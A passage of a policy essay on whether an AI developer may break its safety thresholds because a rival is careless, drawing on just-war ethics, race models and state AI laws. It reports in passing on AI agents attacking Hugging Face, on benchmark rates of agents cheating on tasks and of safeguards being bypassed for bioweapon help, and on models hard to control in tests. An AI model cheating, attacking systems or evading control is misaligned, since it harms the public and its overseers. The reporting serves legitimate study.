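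OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would unilaterally slow development by a significant amount because of a policy like this. OpenAI paused some of its training partly because of "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, so it acted before it was clear whether Astra met it. But the Hugging Face break-in had just made the danger much easier to see than in the cases that worry Karnofsky, and he feared a pause of years rather than weeks.

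### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's announcement in November is another test of his argument. In the securities filing mentioned earlier, an amended S-1, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Under its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase and that progress will accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, so a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

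Anthropic broke no commitment by meeting the threshold, because it must delay only in the situations Appendix A describes. It is less clear whether any existing Anthropic model counts as "highly capable", because the company relied on expectations about later models. But the promise for a company in the lead also covers a model it will "imminently" develop, so Anthropic cannot disregard it merely because the model does not exist yet.

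The old policy might have had much more drastic consequences, because one of the thresholds that Karnofsky feared would force a pause also concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic measured it differently, so nobody can be sure that the company would have crossed it in November. If it had, the rewrite that removed the requirement to pause came less than nine months before that requirement would have applied.

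Karnofsky could point out that Anthropic made a worrying admission once doing so no longer required it to stop. A critic could reply that the admission now has much milder consequences for the company and therefore protects the public less. Both may be right. But the November statement does not show that a rival's conduct can release a developer from its promise, because Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise in February.

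### Whether the old promise was conditional

Anthropic might say that its commitment was conditional from the start. Karnofsky notes that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was promising to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

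In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka gives a specific example of the broken assurances he complains about. He says Anthropic employees told him that the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. He replied that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Nearly all of them dismissed the idea, and some told him he lacked the expertise to judge. This is one person's recollection, but Anthropic later made the change he predicted.

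The wording of the old exceptions does not help Anthropic much either. The 2024 footnote applied if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangering the world. Anthropic defended its rewrite as preparation for a future in which careful developers might fall behind, not as a response to a rival that had already met those conditions, and it used its general power to revise the policy. Anthropic therefore withdrew the old commitment, which did not lapse under its own terms. Withdrawal is more open than a secret breach, but it gives less support to the idea that rivals had already cancelled the promise.

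### Pointing to the other developers

Even a clearly conditional promise can have a bad condition. Each developer can say that its model adds little given everyone else's models. In the earlier example, Lab A and Rival B could each put its marginal contribution at 0.2 percentage points, although their models together added 2.2. Those contributions total 0.4 points, so neither company accepts responsibility for the remaining 1.8.

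The philosopher Derek Parfit described this kind of mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. The developers are less culpable than the gunmen because they do not want anyone to die, but they make the same error if they count only the last 0.2 points.

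Marginal risk still matters when a company is deciding what to do. If Rival B had already released its model and nobody could withdraw it, Lab A would prevent only a small part of the danger by waiting. But it would be a mistake to treat that part as the whole of Lab A's responsibility, especially if Lab A could have helped prevent Rival B's release. OpenAI's clause partly guards against this mistake by requiring a company to stay more careful than the rival it cites, a limit that Anthropic's 2024 footnote lacked.

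### What a clause can excuse

A well-written clause can let a developer loosen its safeguards without breaking a promise. If Lab A told its staff, customers and legislators exactly when it would loosen its safeguards, and later did so under those conditions, they could not complain that it had deceived them, even if they thought the clause unwise.

The strangers whom the model endangers, however, never agreed that the commitment could lapse. Suppose a factory's contract with its customers allows it to switch off its filters whenever a competitor does. The customers have no grounds to complain if the factory uses the clause, but the people who drink from the river downstream do, because they never signed the contract. The competitor's pollution may affect how much extra harm the factory does, but it does not make that harm permissible.

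International law recognises a similar limit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can sometimes suspend a treaty after another party seriously violates it, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. A government cannot mistreat its prisoners of war because the enemy has mistreated others, since the prisoners are not responsible for that mistreatment. Although Lab A's threshold is not a treaty, the people it protects are likewise not responsible for Rival B's conduct.

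A clause therefore removes the wrong of breaking one's word, but leaves open whether the company wrongs the people it endangers. The clause can include a condition that protects them, as OpenAI's does by ruling out a meaningful increase in overall risk. If that condition holds, they have much less reason to complain, but only because the risk is low, which would protect them equally if the company had never written the clause. A developer that invokes an exception owes those it made the promise to proof that the stated conditions hold, and owes everyone else a justification for the danger.

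## Whether the danger is near and the breach would avert it

Lab A can justify endangering strangers only if Rival B is likely to release a dangerous model soon and Lab A's early release is likely to prevent that. Walzer's requirement of imminence concerns only the first condition. A remedy can be useless even when the danger is near, as the Butt Report suggested of British bombing in 1941.

### Four ways an early release might work

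If customers sign long contracts with Lab A in the six weeks before Rival B's launch, Rival B will earn less from launching on time and may decide to finish its safeguard first. But the leading AI companies overtake one another so often that a six-week lead is unlikely to make much lasting difference. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes the three leading American developers as taking turns at the top that autumn in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

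A release can also help a competitor catch up. Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation. As 佘 recounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and US security agencies have all taken action against distillation, and some people think Chinese developers owe their progress to it. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, replies that its gains came from its own technical innovations. 佘 sides with Moonshot, because the company released a better model after the Americans strengthened their defences against copying. Whoever is right, Lab A can't assume that its release would only slow Rival B.

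Another hope is to build defences before the rival's model arrives, and this has some support in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how far the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, are ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

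Defenders don't always gain from moving first, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. So many serious vulnerabilities emerged that month that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks more people and resources have since gone into patching, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* answers that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

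Biological defences take even longer to put in place. A software company can send out a patch overnight, but a new vaccine or a national stock of masks takes months or years, so a six-week lead would achieve little. The people who build defences also don't need a public release. Lab A could let vetted vaccine researchers use the model on its own servers. That might still break the promise, depending on what Lab A meant by "release", but it would expose the public to much less danger.

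Lab A might also seek influence over the rules. Officials may listen more closely to a company with a leading product, and the revenue would pay for lobbying. But this plan would work only if the release brought influence, Lab A used it to press for strict rules, a government adopted them, and they bound Rival B in time. If each step had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the plan would have about a 24% chance of success. For the last step, 70% seems too high, because Rival B's launch is six weeks away. Lab A would also be poorly placed to argue for holding other companies to their thresholds just after breaking its own.

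Finally, the breach might alarm a government into acting. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to prevent similar incidents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It also reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but chose not to publish it. The Next Web describes the framework as voluntary and says that it reportedly leaves out open models, so it might not cover Rival B. An alarmed government might equally act against Lab A, since only Lab A has released anything.

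Defenders of the threshold would point out that Lab A can warn officials privately. Perhaps officials would ignore a private warning and respond only to a release. But Lab A would then be endangering people to get a government's attention, which is harder to defend than creating a danger it foresees and hopes to avoid.

### When the rival releases anyway

Each of these plans fails if Rival B keeps to its schedule, and the public then faces two dangerous models. A short calculation shows how likely success must be to make the gamble worthwhile.

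Let r be the chance that Rival B releases its model if Lab A waits, and p_R the chance of a catastrophe if it does. Let p_A be the chance of a catastrophe from Lab A's own breach, and q the chance that the breach stops a release that would otherwise have happened. Suppose that the two dangers are independent, so that neither model makes a catastrophe from the other more or less likely. The total risk is then:

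- if Lab A waits: r × p_R
- if Lab A breaches: p_A + (1 − p_A) × r × (1 − q) × p_R

The second line is the chance that Lab A's model leads to a catastrophe, plus the chance that it doesn't but Rival B's model does.

Suppose r is 80%, p_R is 10% and p_A is 5%. These numbers are invented and differ from the earlier ones for the two labs. If Lab A waits, the risk is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Suppose instead that Lab A releases its model, and that this breach has a one in four chance of stopping Rival B. The probability that Rival B's model still comes out is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, and the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 10.7%. The release increases the total risk even though Lab A's model is half as dangerous as Rival B's.

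The breach reduces the risk only if q is greater than

[p_A / (1 − p_A)] ÷ [r p_R / (1 − r p_R)],

which is the odds of a catastrophe from Lab A's model divided by the odds of one if Lab A waits. Here that comes to about 0.6. The required chance of success changes a good deal with the other estimates.

| Chance that Rival B releases | Risk if it does | Risk from Lab A's breach | Risk if Lab A waits | Chance of success needed |
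|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 8% | 61% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 9% | 8% | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, Lab A's model is safer than Rival B's, at 9% against 10%. But Lab A would certainly release its model, whereas Rival B might not, so the breach raises the risk even if it is sure to work. For the breach to lower the risk, Lab A's model must be safer than Rival B's by enough to make up for both the chance that Rival B's model never appears and the chance that the breach fails.

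The assumption of independence counts against Lab A, because the same attackers might misuse either model. In the extreme case, where Lab A's model adds no risk once Rival B's is available, the required chance of success in the main example falls from about 60% to 25%. The breach might also make Rival B less careful. If a failed breach led Rival B to hurry, and the risk from its model rose from 10% to 12%, the required chance would be about 67%.

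The earlier estimate of the chance of success Lab A would need was lower, at about one in seven. It assumed that Rival B was certain to release, that the two dangers mostly overlapped, and that a successful breach would keep Rival B's unprotected model off the market for a year after Lab A's safeguard was ready. If the dangers were independent, Lab A would need a chance of nearly one in three. If Rival B were also only 80% likely to release, Lab A would need about two in five.

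Lab A could also wait for more information about Rival B before acting. Suppose that in the main example it would learn for certain, shortly before the launch date, whether Rival B was going ahead. If Lab A released its model only if Rival B was going ahead, with a 60% chance of stopping it, the overall risk would be about 7%, compared with 8% if Lab A acted at once with the same chance of success. A late breach might be less likely to work, but waiting would still carry less risk as long as the chance of success stayed above 47%.

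Planned releases are sometimes cancelled. OpenAI intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. A competitor that had broken its own safety threshold in mid-September to pre-empt that launch would have endangered the public because of a product that never appeared.

### What race models assume and find

Economists and political scientists have studied similar choices with mathematical models of races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level.

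A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

For two teams with enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and about 42% if each knows both. Halving the enmity lowers these two risks to 19% and 23%. With five teams and e = 1, the risk when every team knows all the capabilities rises to 67%.

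More knowledge can increase the danger because teams learn when cutting corners will help them win. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to full safety. This is the most caution it can take without giving the second team a reason to overtake it by taking more risks. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and almost none when the lead is close to zero. Lab A and Rival B are only weeks apart, so they are close to the dangerous end of this range.

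In this model, the most capable team always wins if everyone's capability is known. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They consider two states and add a number m for how decisive a lead is. The probability that the first state wins is

e^(m k₁) / (e^(m k₁) + e^(m k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With a lead of 0.2, the first state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10.

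Decisiveness was low in early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In their main example, this happens when m, their measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of a side giving up when it learns the race is hopeless outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

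This gives some support to a different policy for Lab A, which is to tell Rival B honestly how their models compare. If the lead in AI changes hands every few weeks, a single launch is probably not very decisive, and telling Rival B might reduce the danger. The conclusion would change if the first company to automate its research could stay ahead for good.

A public launch is a riskier way to share the same information. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made the programme urgent, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so they hardly test it.

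Neither model shows that an early release would stop a rival. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner ever builds its AI, so in their model finishing first removes the danger from everyone else by definition, much as if q were 100%. Whether finishing first would remove that danger is the point in dispute in Lab A's case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption in an extension, where overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety level and the loser's. The more weight the loser has, the greater the risk. Each side bears the full burden of its own caution but has less control over whether a disaster happens, so it takes less care. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, giving the two sides equal weight can cut the safety level each chooses by 45%. The extension is closer to a world with two dangerous AI models on sale, though in it both still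 contribute to one disaster, which is assumed to harm both sides equally. But a company's managers may suffer much less from an epidemic than the people it kills.

### Two overestimated rivals

The race to build the atomic bomb began with a mistake about how far a feared rival would get. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him that Germany might build such a bomb. He later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb", a remark that Newsweek printed in 1947 and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote.

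The decision to start the American programme was still reasonable. Information was scarce, and a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a large effort. The risks the programme took later are harder to defend. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, for the claim that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, although some of the scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

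The second misjudgement concerned missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but later admitted he had been bluffing. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

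The discovery did not end the build-up. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000 missiles, nearly all of them after learning that the gap was imaginary. Other motives had no doubt taken over by then. Lab A could be in a similar position if it released its model and then learned that Rival B had been months from launching, because it would already have customers who depended on the model and revenue it did not want to lose.

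AI companies have the same reasons to exaggerate their own progress and to believe high estimates of their rivals'. Rival B may exaggerate its progress to attract investors, as Khrushchev exaggerated his to impress the Americans. Lab A could use a high estimate of Rival B's progress to justify launching early, just as the Air Force could use a high estimate of Soviet strength to justify a larger missile force.

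Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than the Americans had expected, and Sputnik took them by surprise. So Lab A should not assume that Rival B is further behind than it looks. But Lab A's managers have a commercial interest in believing that the danger is near, so they should be more suspicious of evidence that it is near than of evidence that it is not. The risk that at least one developer will be mistaken grows when several are estimating one another's progress.

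### How well developers can judge a rival's capability

Lab A would have better public evidence than the Air Force had, at least about models that people can already use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lab A could use such figures to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a given capability.

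The answer depends heavily on the test, however. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice Kimi's gap on the general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies that model as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI published the comparison before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so part of the difference may be due to timing. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One possible explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions.

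An error of a few months would matter a great deal to Lab A, because it needs to know whether Rival B will have a dangerous biological capability in six weeks, and whether it will have one before Lab A's own safeguard is ready in five months. Lab A cannot learn either from a general index.

All these measurements also cover only public models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Rival B's model is still private, so Lab A would have to infer its abilities from leaks, job advertisements, chip purchases and the company's announcements. Karnofsky admitted, when he defended Anthropic's new policy, that even Anthropic often cannot do this.

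Even an announced model can be hard to check. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until then. Moonshot also said that it had reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights. A competitor that thought Moonshot careless would have had to decide within those eleven days whether to believe that claim.

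### Behaviour and care

A developer can now consult independent tests of how its rivals' products behave. Most public data on the safety of AI models still comes from the companies that make them, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

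Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and found very large differences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA also reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Another benchmark, closer to Lab A's case, measures how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards extracts help with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, and companies can ban users who keep trying. But the example shows that a model can be about twice as well protected as another and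 still be open to a persistent attacker.

These results would help Lab A argue that a particular product was dangerous, but they would not show that the company behind it was careless in general. Google's models had cheating rates of 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%, so a competitor could reach very different conclusions about the company depending on which one it examined. Rival B's next model might be much better protected than its last one, or much worse.

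A careful company must also do many things that outsiders cannot test by using its products, such as protecting its weights from theft, monitoring its agents inside the company, and listening to staff who report problems. An OpenAI model has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, but four months before its release, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were earlier models, and OpenAI has since tightened its security. Even so, the later model's score gives no sign of the incident, and the incident was a poor guide to how that model would behave.

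Lab A's estimate of the danger from Rival B is therefore likely to be rough, and a modest error could reverse the decision. In the main example, Rival B's model carried a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose Rival B had quietly removed some of the most dangerous biological knowledge from its model, much as Moonshot says it reduced Kimi's hacking ability, and the true risk was 6%. With an 80% chance that Rival B releases its model, the risk from waiting would be 4.8%. Lab A's own model would carry a 5% risk, so the breach would raise the overall risk even if it were certain to stop Rival B.

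## Whether a private company may declare the emergency

Even if Lab A estimated the danger from Rival B perfectly, it might have no right to act on the estimate, because Walzer's exemption belongs to leaders of political communities. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he writes that a person under attack may strike only the attacker and may not harm bystanders, even to save his own life, whereas communities in an emergency seem to have wider rights. He is not sure he can fully explain the difference. In *Emergency Ethics* he connects it with the duties of office. He thinks no government may risk the life of the whole community if it has any way to avert the danger, even an immoral one.

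Lab A's directors hold no such office. Shareholders chose them, and the people an early release would endanger cannot remove them. Parliament could have dismissed Churchill's government, and its debate on the failed campaign in Norway had ended Chamberlain's premiership in May 1940. Coady feared that Walzer's reasoning would extend the exemption to corporations, and the lack of any such check on them is one reason to resist that extension.

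A government gets its authority from the people it protects, and that authority doesn't by itself justify harming others, such as the Germans Churchill's air force bombed, who had no vote in Britain. But most of the people Lab A would endanger belong to the public it claims to protect, so they can fairly ask who appointed it.

They might also suffer losses that no company could repay. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. A government that misjudges an emergency can at least tax and borrow to help the survivors.

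### Acting without office

Lab A's best reply is that someone who can prevent a catastrophe needs no public office when no official will act. A passer-by may break a car window to save a child from the heat. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people living under a government leave the use of force to it, but may defend themselves when an attacker gives them no time to appeal to a judge and the harm could be irreparable. Lab A's managers might say that they too have nobody to appeal to. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI and that President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves.

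Breaking the window damages property, whereas Lab A would put lives at risk. A closer case is a farmer who sees a wildfire heading for a town and can't reach the fire brigade. She burns a strip of land in its path so that the wildfire will run out of fuel, knowing that her fire might spread to her neighbours. Most people would probably think she was right, although she holds no office and the neighbours never agreed. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar idea when it excused a San Francisco official who had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading. The court traced his right to do so to natural rights that exist independently of government.

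Small changes to the case make the farmer's position much weaker. If the wildfire is a day away and the fire station is ten minutes down the road, she must drive there first. If she has seen only smoke and her neighbours think it comes from a bonfire, she needs better evidence before she lights anything. And if she sells timber and her fire would drive up its price, the neighbours would want someone else to judge whether the town was in danger.

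Lab A has all three problems. It has six weeks, which is long enough to appeal to somebody. Its evidence about Rival B is rough, and it stands to profit. Its position would be stronger if it had taken its evidence to the government and received no answer. But if a competent authority had studied the evidence and told Lab A to wait, the company could no longer say that nobody was in charge.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the same problem about building superintelligence at all. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. He is unsure, but he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility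 to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". Likewise, the farmer who lights her own fire should keep trying to reach the brigade.

### The company's stake in the answer

A breach that saved the world would probably also win Lab A customers. Anthropic's recent share sale gives an idea of the sums involved. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and went public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). For a company of that size, a release that raised the share price by a tenth of one percent would be worth $1.5 billion to shareholders. Such sums can affect how even honest executives read uncertain evidence about a rival.

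Anthropic acknowledges this pressure and says it has guarded against it. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, which pledges to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain the legal form. He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

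This protects directors who want to give up profit for the public's sake. It does much less when they believe, as Lab A's directors would, that the profitable course will also save the public. Outsiders have little power to challenge that belief. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company has promised to benefit them. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit, and for a listed company the required stake is at most $2 million in shares.

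Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a further check because it must approve some risk reports, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of improving AI. A company that has told investors this would find it hard to judge impartially whether a rival's progress was an emergency.

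The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's safety "branding" with its conduct. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also object to the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy and accuse the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which describes well how Lab A might go wrong.

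Anthropic still holds that a careful developer can do more for safety at the frontier than outside it. The statement is also unfair to say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, because the company published the new policy and its reasons. Some signatories, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company, have commercial interests of their own. Others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want AI built as fast as possible. The more than 1,000 signatures are good evidence that people with very different views distrust Anthropic's judgment of its own case. The signatories would probably disagree about what Anthropic, or Lab A, should do instead.

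### Doubts among the staff

A developer's employees know more about its unreleased models than any outsider, and some don't trust their executives to decide. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. She wrote that many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, because the models have proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees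 told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several called the executives out of touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The company cited a recent training delay as an example.

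Mills's sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small part of two large workforces. Still, employees who oppose releasing their company's best product are usually arguing against their own financial interest, which makes their doubts more credible. Lab A's board should hear from its safety staff directly, not only through the executives who favour the release. If the company's own experts oppose the release, Lab A will have trouble convincing anyone outside the company.

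Some of the people Mills spoke to would keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the same executives would still decide how to use the models, and outsiders would see less of what they did.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It covers companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If Lab A is one of them, and its threshold is part of the framework the statute requires, knowingly breaching that threshold would be illegal as well as a broken promise.

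However, the company may change the framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute does not require anyone outside the company to approve the change, or specify whether the change can take effect before it is published. Lab A would be safest publishing the change before releasing the model. The law does much more to stop a company from violating its published framework than to stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

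SB 53 has no exception for emergencies or careless rivals. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it may disregard information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". Lab A therefore could not discount its model's weapons advice on the ground that Rival B's model gives the same advice. Anthropic made the same distinction in the footnote to its 2023 policy. The nearest thing to an exception is that the statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

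A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase the risk, so Lab A's deliberate release would not count until somebody was hurt.

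The state would probably find out anyway. When Lab A released the model, it would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it had taken to follow its framework. It would then have to admit the breach or break the law again, because the statute also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. Employees who work on safety incidents could also report the violation to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than one millionth of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

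The duty may also not cover some promises. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from its official framework under the California law, for practices that can go beyond legal requirements. It is unclear whether breaking a promise that appears only there would violate the duty to follow its framework, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended act follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that ban would have bound Lab A regardless of its framework. The amended act drops the ban and,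 like SB 53, makes no allowance for a rival's conduct.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they have set in advance. They must send any update of their safety framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The code has no exception that lets a company accept more risk because a competitor is careless.

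The AI Act contains an emergency exception for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in policing or hiring. It lets a national authority authorise a system before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The exception does not cover releases of general-purpose models like Lab A's, but it shows that European lawmakers normally left this kind of decision to an official rather than to the company applying.

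### Alleged violations

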